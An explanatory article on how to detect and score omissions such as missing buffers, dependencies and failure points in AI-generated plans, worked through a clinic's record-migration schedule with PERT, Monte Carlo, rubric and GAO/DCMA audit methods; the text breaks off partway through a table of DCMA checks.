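# Scoring AI-generated plans for missing contingency time, dependencies and failure points

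## What plans leave out and how omissions are counted

A plan omission is something a plan lacks but should contain, given what its author could have known at the time. Omissions have become a practical problem because people now ask language models for project schedules, event plans and military staff work. A fluent plan with no false statements can still fail if it allows no time for delays, leaves out a task that another task depends on, or ignores a likely way for the work to go wrong. The methods for counting omissions come from older fields. Auditors of large projects inspect the links between tasks, hospital safety staff check each step of a procedure for ways it could fail, and researchers who test search engines score an answer by the key facts it includes.

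Suppose a clinic wants to move its patient records to new software and asks a language model for a plan. The answer is short:

| Task | Duration | Starts after | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configure the new software | 3 weeks | (start) | 1–3 |
| Copy the patient records | 3 weeks | configuration | 4–6 |
| Train the staff | 2 weeks | configuration | 4–5 |
| Switch over to the new software | 1 week | copying | 7 |

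The plan's faults are all omissions. Its promised total of seven weeks adds up correctly (3 + 3 + 1, with training alongside the copying), and its tasks are part of real migrations. NHS England's *Overview of a migration*, a chapter in a guide for doctors' practices that change record systems, lists copying, training and switching over among its thirteen steps.

### Four omissions in one plan

Configuration, copying and switch-over follow one another without a gap, so a one-week delay in any of them pushes the finish to week 8. Contingency time, also called a buffer, is time that a schedule reserves for delays nobody can predict individually. GAO's *Schedule Contingency*, part of a scheduling guide from the US Government Accountability Office, places it between the day the last task should finish and the day the organization has committed to. The clinic's plan has no contingency time because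 those are the same day.

Training has a week to spare, since it ends in week 5 and the switch-over begins in week 7. Schedulers call this float, but training's spare week doesn't help if the copying runs late. GAO therefore distinguishes float, which results from the links between tasks, from contingency, which comes from an analysis of what might delay the project.

The plan also lacks two dependencies. A dependency means that one task cannot start or finish until another task, decision or delivery is complete. All practice staff need training on the new system for the day it goes live, according to NHS England's *Go live*, but the plan makes the clinic's switch-over depend only on the copying. A calendar would not show the missing link, because training happens to end a week before the switch-over starts. But if the trainer fell ill for three weeks, the schedule would still have the clinic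 switch in week 7, before staff had finished learning the software.

The other missing dependency is on the old supplier. Copying begins when that company exports the clinic's data and hands it to the new supplier, a step that NHS England's *Initial data production* covers. NHS England's *Pre migration tasks* warns that suppliers' notice periods can run to several weeks and that late notice may affect the whole timeline. If the old supplier needs five weeks and the clinic asks on the first day, copying cannot start until week 6 and the switch-over finishes at the end of week 9. If the clinic doesn't ask until the configuration is finished, the total is 3 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 12 weeks. The plan includes both training and switch-over and omits only the link between them, but it omits the export entirely, and this difference matters for anyone trying to detect such gaps.

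Finally, the plan leaves out what happens if the copied records are corrupt. This is a failure point, a specific place in a plan where something can go wrong and affect the result. It is similar to a "failure mode" in safety engineering. *Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, a glossary entry from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes a procedure of mapping every step of a process, then working out how each step can go wrong, how likely someone is to catch the error, and what follows if nobody does.

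A planner could have known about this risk. *Transitions from One Electronic Health Record to Another* (Huang, Koppel and colleagues, 2020) lists data integrity during migration as a recognized challenge, and *Toward Safer Diagnoses*, a review of diagnostic errors, lists corrupted data and mismatched patient records among the results of changing systems. The usual protection takes time. In NHS England's *Data checking*, practices compare old and new records in two or three rounds of three to five days each, and the supplier fixes faults between rounds. In *Kick off*, also from NHS England, practices name the situations that would force a return to the old system and plan for that return. The clinic's plan includes neither the record checks nor a way to return to the old system.

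### Why checking for truth or likeness misses them

The standard way to check a machine-written text for truth is to have a program split it into single claims, check each against a trusted source, and report the share that the source supports. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) call this method decompose-then-verify in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*. Suppose the clinic's plan yields twelve claims and the source supports all of them, for a score of 12/12. Deleting a sentence that carried one of those claims removes it from both the numerator and the denominator, so the score becomes 11/11, which is still 100%, however much the clinic needed that sentence.

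*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), a method for detecting omissions in summaries, begins by distinguishing metrics that evaluate the information present in a text from methods that assess whether the expected information is there. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, describes the difficulty of detecting omissions: "an omission leaves no text to point at."

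Fact-checking the clinic's seven-week total would not identify which piece of the plan is missing. The total looks doubtful, because NHS England gives 12 to 16 weeks as typical from ordering a new system to going live, though the clinic may be counting from a later point than the order. But a plan with the same gaps and a fourteen-week total would pass the check.

Comparison with a model answer fails in a different way. An expert writes one good plan, and a program or a reader scores other plans by how closely they resemble it. The clinic's plan would score fairly well, since it shares its tasks, their order and most of its vocabulary with any competent plan for the same job. Its four missing lines would lower the score a little, but so would four harmless differences, such as training the staff in two groups where the expert trained them in one, and the score wouldn't distinguish the two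 cases. Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) rejected similarity scoring in *MA-Bench*, a test of how well language models do the first stage of military planning, because two planning documents can differ in wording, organization and emphasis and both be sound. They instead listed each thing that a sound plan must establish and checked for each one separately. Most of the failures they recorded were omissions.

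### Lists, rubrics and graders

Such a set of required items is a reference list, and it serves as the answer key when someone scores the plan. As Wanner and colleagues recount, the practice goes back to work on search engines in 2003, when Voorhees introduced the "nugget", a minimal piece of information useful for answering a query, with a label of either "vital" or "okay". A bare reference list for the clinic might have eight items:

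1. configure the software
2. copy the records
3. train the staff
4. switch over
5. contingency time before the promised date
6. switch-over waits for the end of training
7. copying waits for the old supplier's export
8. a response to corrupt records

The plan has the first four and lacks the rest.

One grader might accept the plan on item 6 because training comes earlier on the calendar, while another might reject it because the switch-over could start even if training ran late. A rubric settles such questions in advance. It is a reference list whose items have conditions for passing and failing, and usually weights. In the format that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues use, item 6 would become a question (does the plan hold the switch-over until training is complete?), a pass condition (it names completed training as a condition for switching over), a fail condition (it schedules training but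 lets the switch-over start before training is complete), a source for the requirement, and a weight. Their weights are 9 for an item whose absence breaks the analysis, 5 for one whose absence materially weakens it and 2 for a useful nuance, with negative weights for specific mistakes. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for this kind of scoring, allows graded scales and unordered categories as well as yes-or-no items.

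A person or a model grader then checks the plan against the list. A model grader, which many researchers call an "LLM judge", is a language model that decides whether a plan or other text meets a requirement. Rao and Callison-Burch describe rubric-based grading by language models as standard practice. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, gives two reasons for grading automatically: it can handle large numbers of results, and it treats different systems alike.

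### Recall, precision, false alarms and kappa

Recall is the share of required items that a plan includes. The clinic's plan includes four of eight, so its recall is 50%. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) defines comprehensiveness similarly, as the share of relevant facts that a text includes.

Precision is the share of a plan's listed items that belong in it. All four tasks in the clinic's plan belong, so its precision is 100%. Adding "repaint the waiting room" as a fifth task would lower it to 80%. The plan's problem is its 50% recall, which means it leaves out half the items it needs.

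Recall and precision also apply to graders, but are defined differently. A grader's recall is the share of real omissions it finds, and its precision is the share of its complaints that are correct. If a grader makes five complaints about the clinic's plan and three of them match three of the four real omissions, its recall is 3/4, or 75%, and its precision is 3/5, or 60%.

The false alarm rate is the share of sound plans or texts that a grader wrongly reports as incomplete. A grader that objects to 5 of 50 sound plans has a false alarm rate of 10%. The effect on a user depends on how many of the plans are sound. Suppose 10 of 100 plans are incomplete and the grader catches 8 of them. At a false alarm rate of 10%, it also wrongly reports 9 of the 90 sound plans. Only 8 of its 17 reports are right, a precision of 47% at the level of whole plans.

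Kappa measures agreement between graders after removing what chance would produce; 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. For two graders the formula is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders each judge the same 100 items, each marks half of them "present", and they agree on 80. Chance alone would give agreement on 50, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. The correction for chance matters most when one verdict is much more common than the other. If both graders mark 90 of the 100 items "present", the agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the same 80 agreements give a kappa of about −0.11. In this case, the graders never agree that an item is missing. Cohen's kappa is for two graders, and Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to larger panels.

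### Where the evidence comes from

The easiest evidence to collect is the plan's own structure. GAO's *Incomplete and Dangling Logic* has a general rule that every task except the start and the finish should have at least one task before it and one after it. Training in the clinic's plan has nothing after it, so a checker can flag it without knowing anything about clinics. The rule can't detect the missing export, because it covers only links between listed tasks. GAO's *Ten Best Practices* accordingly treats capturing all the activities and sequencing them as separate practices. To use this evidence, a checker needs explicit tasks, durations and links, and a promised date distinct from the date the last task ends. Someone must first convert a prose plan into this form, and if they add a missing link out of common sense, that omission won't be counted.

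A reference list can cover what the structure cannot, including the export and the corrupt records. It requires people who know the work and documents that justify each item. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues require every item to contain a single claim, to have a yes-or-no answer that a grader can observe in the submitted text, to cite a source, to make sense without the background documents, and to duplicate no other item. They also freeze the list before grading, so that every plan is graded against the same one. The NHS guide would supply much of the material for the clinic's list, but some choices would remain. According to its overview, training usually happens in the two to three weeks immediately before go-live, while NHS England's *Training* strongly recommends finishing all end-user training at least six weeks before. Whoever writes the list must pick one or write an item loose enough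 to accept both.

A grader without a list of expected items can search the plan for omissions. A University of Maryland article for project managers suggests uploading a schedule to a language model and asking it to find hidden dependencies and thin testing or data migration work, with a person reading the output and discarding whatever looks invented. Fox and colleagues distinguish this open question, "is anything missing?", from the narrower task of checking named facts one by one. A search needs no answer key for the plan being graded, but the grader's recall and false alarm rate are unknown until someone tests it on texts with a known omission and on matching texts without one. For clinical notes, the consultation transcript establishes which facts the note could contain, but plans have no transcript, so the grader has to supply much of that knowledge itself.

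The last source is the actual timeline, which records the dates and durations of the completed work. Using it requires finished work, an unaltered copy of the original plan, and dated records. Moloney and Sundareswaran (2026), in *Examining Electronic Medical Record Migration in a Team-Based Primary Care Clinic*, reconstructed such a timeline for an eleven-physician practice in Ontario from 545 emails, minutes and other documents, whose dates were more accurate than what people recalled in interviews. Even with these records, the project's length depends on the starting point chosen. The move was completed in November 2024, 33 months after the physicians first raised the idea in February 2022 and 25 months after they committed to a new vendor in October 2022. A comparison with any plan therefore has to use the plan's own start and finish.

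The records must also show why dates moved. A late finish may come from an omission, from bad luck, or from the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own work will take. In the Ontario case, the documented causes included the time for extracting data, testing data transfers and quality assurance.

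## When something absent counts as an omission

Any plan leaves out infinitely many things, so a score needs a standard for identifying the few absences that are defects. A reviewer would mark down the clinic's plan for leaving out the old supplier's export, but not for leaving out earthquakes or the color of the new login screen.

Philosophers have the same trouble when they ask whether a failure to act can cause something. In *Cause by Omission and Norm*, Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard (2016) discuss Mary, who agrees to water Sam's plant but doesn't, and the plant dies. It would have lived if Mary had watered it, but it would also have lived if George Bush had, and nobody holds him responsible. Henne and his colleagues defend Sarah McGrath's answer that an omission is a cause only if the missing act would normally have prevented the result, where "normally" includes what someone was supposed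 to do. To test whether ordinary people judge this way, they had 58 participants read about a player in an invented ball game who fails to warn a teammate. When the rules allowed a warning, 21 of 29 people agreed that the silence caused the teammate's exit. When the rules forbade it, 7 of 29 did, although a warning would have made the same difference in both versions. The sample was small and the question was about causes, not plans. Still, the results suggest that for an absence to count, people want a norm that someone failed to meet as well as a missing act that would have helped.

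For a plan, the argument that an absence is a defect has three premises:

1. A competent planner would have included the item, given what was then known.
2. Including it would change a decision, a date or a safeguard.
3. The plan does not contain it in any form.

The export satisfies all three conditions because NHS England's guidance covers it, asking for it early brings the finish forward by three weeks, and the clinic's table doesn't mention it. The color of the login screen doesn't count as an omission because including it would change nothing.

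### What a competent planner would include

Competent people disagree about what a plan needs. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) summarizes an experiment in which two hospital teams separately analyzed how staff use the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team listed about 50 ways the process could fail. Only 17 were on both lists, and the teams did not agree on the five most serious.

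Together they named roughly 83 failure points (50 + 50 − 17). If "a competent planner would include it" means that every competent team would, the standard has 17 items, but if one team is enough, it has roughly 83. A plan covering exactly the 17 shared items would have 100% recall against the first standard and about 20% against the second.

Both readings also miss some failures. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the two teams' lists with incident reports from the same hospitals. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of kinds the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed.

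A better question is whether competent planners would agree that the plan needs an item once someone shows it to them with the reasons. Omitted doses would presumably pass. This won't settle everything, though. Shebl and colleagues invited 56 other staff to comment on the teams' work and got three replies, all from senior doctors. One named important gaps, such as checking for allergies, another was content with the list, and the third questioned the scoring scales. Where disagreement of this kind persists, it seems fairer to give the item a low weight or accept either answer than to fail a plan for siding with the wrong expert. (How to compile such a list is a separate problem.)

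The phrase "given what was then known" also limits how much detail a grader can demand. According to GAO's *Capturing All Effort*, the detail in a schedule depends on the information available at the time, and planners add more as the work approaches. GAO's *Best Practices Checklist* allows "planning packages", summary entries for less-defined future work, and says planners should link them to the other tasks. A clinic that hasn't chosen its new software can't list the configuration steps, so one line for configuration is enough.

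### What would make a difference

Accountants face a similar question when they decide what a company's financial statements may leave out. Under the IFRS Foundation's *IFRS Practice Statement 2 Making Materiality Judgements*, information is material if "omitting, misstating or obscuring it" could reasonably affect what investors, lenders and other creditors decide. IPSASB (2025) has nearly the same test for public bodies but adds accountability to the public.

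A company may leave out immaterial information even if a standard describes it as a minimum requirement, and it may have to disclose information that no standard mentions. For someone grading plans, too, a reference list is good evidence of what matters, but an item on it can be irrelevant to a particular clinic.

The threshold for counting something as an omission has to be fairly high. An earlier accounting definition of material information covered anything that "could influence" a decision, and The Accountant reported that some stakeholders feared this would encourage companies to disclose immaterial information. The standard-setters changed the wording to "could reasonably be expected to influence". A grader of plans needs a similarly strict test, because almost any missing precaution could have some influence.

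This premise also protects short plans. A manager who wants one page for a partners' meeting needs the finish date and the main risks, but not the training timetable. However, a lack of space only excuses omitting items that matter less than those the planner kept. In the military planning test by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, briefs had a limit of 3,000 words. Without the limit, eighteen of twenty models scored higher, and the average gain was 0.098 on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1. So some of the omissions came from a lack of room rather than knowledge. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues treat choosing what to include as part of the skill they measure, which is reasonable when every plan has the same limit. When they removed the limit, models that wrote longer briefs tended to score higher, and the correlation between a model's average length and its score rose from 0.26 to 0.70.

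### Present in another form

A plan can meet a need in a way the grader didn't expect. For example, a clinic that keeps its old system running alongside the new one for a month may not need a separate procedure for returning to it. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a system in which language models write rubrics, includes a check for whether a response could get the central question right by another valid route and still fail the criterion. If so, the model should drop the criterion or give it less weight.

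Other cases are harder.

**Contingency time inside a padded estimate.** Suppose copying needs two weeks and the planner wrote three. GAO's *Estimating Durations* rules this out, saying that durations should reflect the most likely conditions, with any margin for risk in separate contingency activities. GAO also advises against storing the margin as a lag, a bare waiting period between two tasks, because a lag has no name and the time can get lost. A grader can't tell from "3 weeks" whether the estimate is padded, so the buffer should count as missing unless the plan mentions it. If the plan says that the estimate includes a spare week, the buffer should count as present but misplaced.

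A plan can name a risk without giving a response or an owner. "Records may be corrupted during copying" is true, but it changes no date and adds no safeguard. A rubric with one claim per item can record that the plan names the risk but omits the response. Whether a missing owner matters depends on how many people are involved. It probably doesn't matter in a practice with one doctor and one receptionist.

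List order implies a dependency when one person works down the list, as in "train the staff, switch over", but not when tasks run in parallel. The clinic's table also has a "Starts after" column, which gives copying as the only condition for the switch-over, so a grader has no reason to infer from the row order that training must come first.

**A general sentence can cover a risk if it tells people what to do.** "The clinic will manage data risks carefully" would fit any project and gives nobody anything to do. "If the new system fails in any way during the first week, the clinic goes back to the old one" covers corrupt records without mentioning them, but only if someone finds them that week. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues are strict about this. One brief failed an item because it said "willing regional partners" where the source documents named seven governments, even though it cited the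 right paragraph three times. The strictness makes sense there because the staff would need to know which governments to call.

**A danger nobody could have foreseen.** If a new law halfway through the project forbids the way the supplier stores data, its absence from the plan is not an omission, because no competent planner would have listed it. A lack of contingency time is still an omission, since a buffer is meant to absorb such delays. But graders should be slow to accept that a danger was unforeseeable. The two hospital teams met in 2009 and did not think of omitted doses, although their own organization's database held reports of them from the three years up to January 2009. A grader who knows how the work turned out will find it harder still to judge whether anyone could have foreseen a danger.

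### Risks the user never mentioned

The sharpest disagreement is over scope. To find gaps in a draft rubric, Rubricon has a model write an answer that satisfies every criterion so far. Another model sees only the user's request and that answer, and lists what is missing. Its instructions exclude caveats about actions the user did not propose, or about facts and scenarios the user did not describe. The test for each item is whether the response still answers the user's actual question correctly without it. If it does, and the item concerns only something the user didn't raise, the model should leave it off the list.

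Suppose the clinic's manager typed, "Write a plan for moving our patient records to new software." Leaving out corrupt records seems not to count as an omission, because the manager never described that scenario. But under the same instructions, an answer can also be missing relevant risks and dependencies implied by the question, so leaving out corrupt records would count after all, as would leaving out the supplier's export.

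A worked example from Tkachenko and colleagues shows how much latitude there is in deciding what counts as an omission. A user in rural Nigeria asks whether lidocaine, a local anesthetic, is available in the village. The gap-finding step added a criterion that the answer should warn against delaying emergency care to search for the drug. The user had not mentioned an emergency, but later pruning did not remove the criterion.

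The main argument for a narrow rule is that it reduces false alarms. If graders may imagine any scenario, they can fail any plan, and planners will respond by adding pages of warnings. Extra criteria can also make scores worse. In the lidocaine example, the rubric's ranking of answers correlated at 0.63 with the ranking from a physician-written rubric. Adding ten criteria lowered the correlation to 0.53, and then removing four, three of them new, raised it to 0.68. One of the removed criteria had penalized the better of two answers for lacking a standard disclaimer. This is evidence against adding too many criteria to a rubric, but it doesn't test the scope rule itself.

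The case for a broad rule is that people often ask for a plan because they haven't done the work before. A manager who has never changed record systems won't know to mention the old supplier's notice period, and may need to hear about it more than anything else in the plan. The removal test suits questions with a correct answer, but it also works poorly here because a seven-week plan with no record checks still "answers" the request.

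Unlike Rubricon, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues include requirements that the planner has to infer. Of their 1,257 requirements, 451 appear in no source document. Models met 33% of the inferred requirements that a good brief should satisfy, against 58% of those stated in a single document, so excluding inferred items would hide the models' weakest area. But the documents supplied the facts for each inference, and the task explicitly asked for risks, mitigations and gaps in the information, so users had in effect asked for things they hadn't mentioned.

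The narrow rule suits bounded requests, such as putting six tasks in order or shortening an existing plan, and users who know the work and have already set the assumptions. The broad rule suits open requests for a plan that someone will carry out, especially if mistakes will be hard to undo. For requests in between, the kind of work is a better guide than the user's wording. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a hospital that assessed risks in its children's intensive care unit because it was replacing its electronic health record. Similarly, moving records makes corrupt data a foreseeable problem even if the manager doesn't mention it, but it doesn't make a flood in the waiting room foreseeable.

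A broad rule also needs Rubricon's safeguard that any specific content a criterion demands must come from the request, from ordinary reasoning about it, or from common knowledge. Otherwise the grader rewards plans for made-up details. The clinic's rubric can require a step for asking the old supplier about its notice period, but it can't require the plan to say that the period is five weeks.

### Omission, error, vagueness and wrong emphasis

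The accounting definition separates omitting, misstating and obscuring, and a grader of plans should keep similar faults apart because they need different repairs. The clinic's line about switching over can illustrate each one. The omission is in the original plan, and the other versions are invented:

| Fault | The line | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Switch over after copying | Training is not a condition |
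| Error | Switch over in week 5, after copying | Copying runs until week 6 |
| Vagueness | Switch over when everything is ready | Nobody can tell whether "everything" includes training |
| Wrong emphasis | Switch over after copying and training (in a footnote to a page about the launch party) | The condition is there, but readers may miss it |

There is no sharp boundary between a vague treatment and an omission, so the rubric's fail condition has to set one. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues sorted 31,882 failed requirements by keywords in the model grader's explanations. About 60% were outright omissions, 8% were incomplete treatments, 2.5% were in the wrong part of the brief, and under 2% were incorrect or unsupported. The keywords left 28% unclassified, so the share of omissions could be a good deal higher. The researchers counted specific wrong moves separately and found about four per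 brief, so the low share of incorrect or unsupported failures doesn't mean the briefs were nearly free of errors.

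## Measuring missing time, dependencies and failure points from the plan itself

A reviewer can find out that the clinic's plan is too short without waiting seven weeks. The durations and links in the plan are enough to estimate how much contingency time it should have included and to find some of the missing dependencies. The reviewer can then go through the tasks one by one to find ways the work could fail. These checks take little effort, and software can do much of the counting. Their main weakness is that they can miss problems with tasks nobody listed.

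### How much contingency time the plan needs

The clinic's plan gives one duration for each task. PERT, a planning method from the 1950s, uses three: a low estimate, the most likely duration and a high estimate. It combines them like this:

mean = (low + 4 × likely + high) / 6

standard deviation = (high − low) / 6

The mean is the average duration to expect, and the standard deviation measures how far durations spread around it. Suppose people who have worked on migrations give the clinic these ranges, in weeks:

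| Task | Low | Likely | High | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configure | 2 | 3 | 7 | 3.5 | 0.83 |
| Copy | 2 | 3 | 10 | 4.0 | 1.33 |
| Switch over | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| Whole chain | | 7 | | 9.0 | 1.65 |

Training is missing from the table because it runs alongside copying, and the formulas only work for tasks that follow one another. The likely durations add up to the promised seven weeks, but the means add up to nine because the ranges are lopsided. Copying, for example, might finish one week early or seven weeks late.

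The squares of the standard deviations add up to 2.72 (0.69 + 1.78 + 0.25), so the standard deviation of the total duration is the square root of that, 1.65 weeks. If the total duration follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), 80% of outcomes fall below a point 0.84 standard deviations above the mean. An 80% chance of finishing therefore needs 9 + 0.84 × 1.65, or about 10.4 weeks. Under the same assumption, the chance of finishing within the promised seven weeks is about 11%.

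So the plan lacks about 3.4 weeks of contingency time, and the first two weeks only give the clinic an even chance of finishing on time. GAO's *Conducting a Schedule Risk Analysis* lets an organization choose a percentage other than 80% based on its tolerance for risk. It gives 70% as an example, which would mean 9.9 weeks for the clinic.

The calculation assumes that the ranges are right, that the tasks run late independently of one another, and that the total is roughly normal, which is a stretch for three lopsided tasks. It also depends on the PERT formulas themselves. Changing one thing at a time gives quite different answers:

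| Change | Weeks needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|
| None | 10.4 |
| Copying takes 6 weeks at worst instead of 10 | 9.3 |
| All three tasks run long or short together | 11.2 |
| A triangular distribution replaces the PERT formulas | nearly 13 |

A triangular distribution rises in a straight line from the low estimate to the likely one and falls in a straight line to the high one. Its mean is (low + likely + high) / 3. The high estimate therefore counts for more, and the clinic's mean total increases from 9 weeks to 11. GAO's *Schedule Risk Analysis with Three-Point Duration Estimates* uses triangular distributions in its worked example.

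Every answer in the table is well above seven weeks, so a grader can safely say that the plan lacks contingency time. The size of the shortfall is far less certain, and a score that took off points for each missing week would partly reflect the grader's choice of formula.

Graders should be most suspicious of the ranges. GAO's *Collecting Anonymous and Unbiased Risk Data* warns against arbitrary percentages and notes that three-point estimates include estimating error and perhaps bias. Ranges can also come from records of past overruns. When several models write plans for the same job, the grader should apply one set of ranges to every plan. If each model supplied its own, the most overconfident model would seem to need the smallest buffer.

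### Parallel branches and schedule simulation

The clinic's switch-over should wait for training as well as copying. Suppose someone adds that dependency, and each of the two branches has a 70% chance of being ready on time. The chance that both are ready is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. For the switch-over to have a 70% chance of starting on time, each branch would need about an 84% chance of being ready.

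Planners call this effect merge bias. In GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, two branches that each have a 60% chance of finishing on time have a 36% chance of both doing so, and a third such branch lowers the chance to 22%. Merge bias also makes the average finish date later. MPUG, a group for users of Microsoft's project software, illustrates this with two parallel tasks that each take one to six days, like the roll of a die. Each task averages 3.5 days, but the slower of the two averages about 4.5.

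Large projects can have dozens of merging branches. GAO describes a Coast Guard ship whose delivery milestone had 57 tasks leading into it, in a schedule with 3,920 activities remaining. The program's review listed one risk. If each of the 57 tasks had a 99% chance of finishing on time, independently of the others, the milestone would have a 56% chance of being on time.

Assuming that task durations are independent causes different errors in chains and parallel branches. In a chain, it makes the total duration look too predictable, because a slow supplier may delay several tasks. With parallel branches, it can make the chance of finishing on time look too low, because branches with a common cause of delay tend to be late together.

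Adding up means can't handle merging branches, so schedulers use a simulation, usually a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation with random numbers. For the clinic it would go as follows:

1. List every task with its links, including the one from training to the switch-over.
2. Give each task a range and a distribution.
3. Draw a random duration for each task from its distribution.
4. Work through the links from the start. Each task begins when the latest of the tasks it waits for has finished.
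5. Record the finishing date, and repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times.
6. Sort the results. The date by which 80% of the runs have finished is the date to promise for an 80% chance.

One run might draw 4 weeks for configuration, 5 for copying, 2 for training and 1 for the switch-over. Copying ends in week 9 and the clinic finishes in week 10. Another run might draw 3, 3, 5 and 1. Training then ends last, in week 8, and the clinic finishes in week 9. In the original plan, which has no link from training to the switch-over, the second run would put the switch-over in week 7, before training had ended. A missing dependency also makes the simulated dates too early, so the plan appears to need less contingency time than it does.

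GAO's example is a house due for completion on February 10. In the simulation, the house had about a 7% chance of being finished by then, and a builder who wanted 70% certainty would have to promise March 2. GAO then tested the independence assumption by adding a 90% correlation between related trades. The median completion date hardly moved, but the date with an 80% chance of being met moved from March 4 to March 9.

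A range also doesn't show why a task might run late. When a construction manager says that drywall could take six days, the cause might be missing materials, bad weather or a late design change. An alternative is to simulate the risks themselves, giving each a probability and lengthening every task it affects if it occurs. In GAO's *Schedule Risk Analysis with Risk Drivers*, this method gave the same house less than a 1% chance of meeting its date and put the 70% date at April 14, six weeks later than the ranges did. Simulating risks is more useful for scoring omissions because a grader can check the plan for each named risk. But the six-week gap is another reason not to treat either date as a measurement.

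GAO also simulated a real project, a veterans' hospital in Las Vegas with 6,098 scheduled activities. Its analysts interviewed 14 experts and included 20 risks in the model. The simulation showed that the hospital was very unlikely to be finished by its deadline of August 29, 2011. It gave a 50% chance of finishing by March 1, 2012 and an 80% chance by May 17. The hospital was finished on December 14, 2011, between the 5th and 10th percentiles of the forecast. GAO was right that the schedule was too short, but the work finished considerably earlier than its model predicted. One project can't show whether the model was too pessimistic, and such forecasts don't account for further steps managers may take to reduce the risks.

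### Scoring the links between tasks

A plan's tasks and dependencies form a graph, with tasks as points and dependencies as arrows. To score the clinic's plan, a grader compares its arrows with the ones the work requires:

| Required link | In the plan? |
|---|---|
| Configuration → copying | Yes |
| Configuration → training | Yes |
| Copying → switch-over | Yes |
| Training → switch-over | No |
| Old supplier's export → copying | No |

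The plan has three of the five required links, so its recall is 0.6. All three of its links are correct, so its precision is 1.

Indirect links need a rule. Configuration has to come before the switch-over, and the plan ensures this without a direct link, because copying waits for configuration and the switch-over waits for copying. A grader who looked only for direct arrows would report an omission where there isn't one. A fair procedure has three parts:

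- Remove from the required list any link that follows from the others.
- Count a required link as present if any chain of links in the plan leads from the first task to the second.
- Count a link in the plan as correct if any chain in the required graph connects those two tasks in the same order.

Recall for dependencies can depend heavily on whether the score counts direct links or all pairs of tasks in which one must precede the other. Ten tasks in a row have nine direct links but 45 such pairs. A plan that lacks only the middle link has 8 of the 9 direct links, for a recall of 0.89. It also loses the order of the 25 pairs with one task on each side of the gap, so recall over pairs is 20/45, or 0.44. The direct count better reflects the work needed to repair the plan, which is adding one link.

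In the clinic's plan, an extra link directly from configuration to the switch-over would be redundant. GAO advises schedulers to remove such links, but they don't change any dates, so it seems better to count them separately than to lower the plan's precision.

These rules assume that each task waits for the previous one to finish, but some links only require the previous task to have started. In GAO's house-building example, painting may begin once workers have started applying texture to the drywall. Nothing waits for the texture to be finished, so the schedule would allow that task to continue until the owner moves in. "Switch over once training has begun" would have the same flaw. A grader should count the required link as missing even though the plan connects the right tasks, because the switchover doesn't wait for training to finish.

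Recent benchmarks differ in how strictly they score dependencies. *DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 233 tasks that required chaining together software tools for disaster response, such as rainfall forecasts and flood maps. A plan passes its dependency accuracy measure only if it has the right tools in the right steps and every dependency matches the reference. The clinic's plan would score 0 on this measure, and would still score 0 if it listed the export correctly and lacked only the link from training.

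Chen and colleagues' strictest measure, an exact match, also requires every input and output to be right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest, at 73.39%, and scores fell sharply for plans of more than two steps. Because one early mistake can spoil everything after it, the researchers also recorded the first step at which each plan went wrong. An all-or-nothing score suits software that will crash on a bad link, but it is too coarse for a clinic because a plan with one missing link would score the same as a plan with none of the right links.

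*Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (Nathan, Guha and Kumar, 2026) gives partial credit for dependencies in a test of 14 models on 500 questions about customer calls. A model grader compares each plan with a reference and awards up to 10 points out of 100 for correct and minimal dependencies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the highest-scoring model overall, got 9.78 of those 10 points, but only 7.07 of 10 for including both databases and call transcripts where a question needed both. In a separate comparison of whole plans, the best model came very close to the reference in just under half of cases.

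The models in that test are now old, but the result still matters for link scores, because a model can connect the steps it lists almost perfectly and still leave steps out. The links in both benchmarks are also easier to spot than the clinic's, because one tool's output is another tool's input. The clinic's switch-over depends on training, but no file passes between them.

### What GAO and the DCMA check

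Auditors had routine checks for schedules long before language models began writing plans. The two best-known American sets come from GAO and the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), which oversees military contractors.

GAO's *Schedule Assessment Guide* (2015) has ten best practices, and GAO's *Update Log* lists no later edition. Eight apply before work begins: the schedule should capture all activities, sequence them, assign resources, set durations, be traceable between its levels of detail, have a valid critical path (the chain of tasks that determines the finish), have reasonable float and include a risk analysis. The other two cover updating the schedule and keeping a baseline. GAO sets no numerical pass marks. According to *Appendix VI*, the severity of an error matters more than the number of errors, because any one error can make the whole network unreliable.

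The DCMA's 14-point assessment does have thresholds. The last published version is in a pamphlet from October 2012, according to Mosaic Projects' *DCMA 14-Point Assessment Metrics*, which explains each check. The table applies them to the clinic's plan, treating configuration as the start and the switch-over as the finish:

| Check | Threshold | Clinic's plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Logic | At most 5% of tasks lack a predecessor or successor | Fails: training has no successor (1 of 4) |
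| 2. Leads (a task starts before its predecessor ends) | None | Passes |
| 3. Lags (waiting time between tasks) | At most 5% of tasks | Passes |
| 4. Link types | At least 90% finish-to-start | Passes |
| 5. Hard date constraints | At most 5% of tasks | Passes |
| 6. High float | At most 5% of tasks above 44 working days | Passes |
| 7. Negative float | None | Passes |
| 8. Long tasks | At most 5% above 44 working days | Passes |
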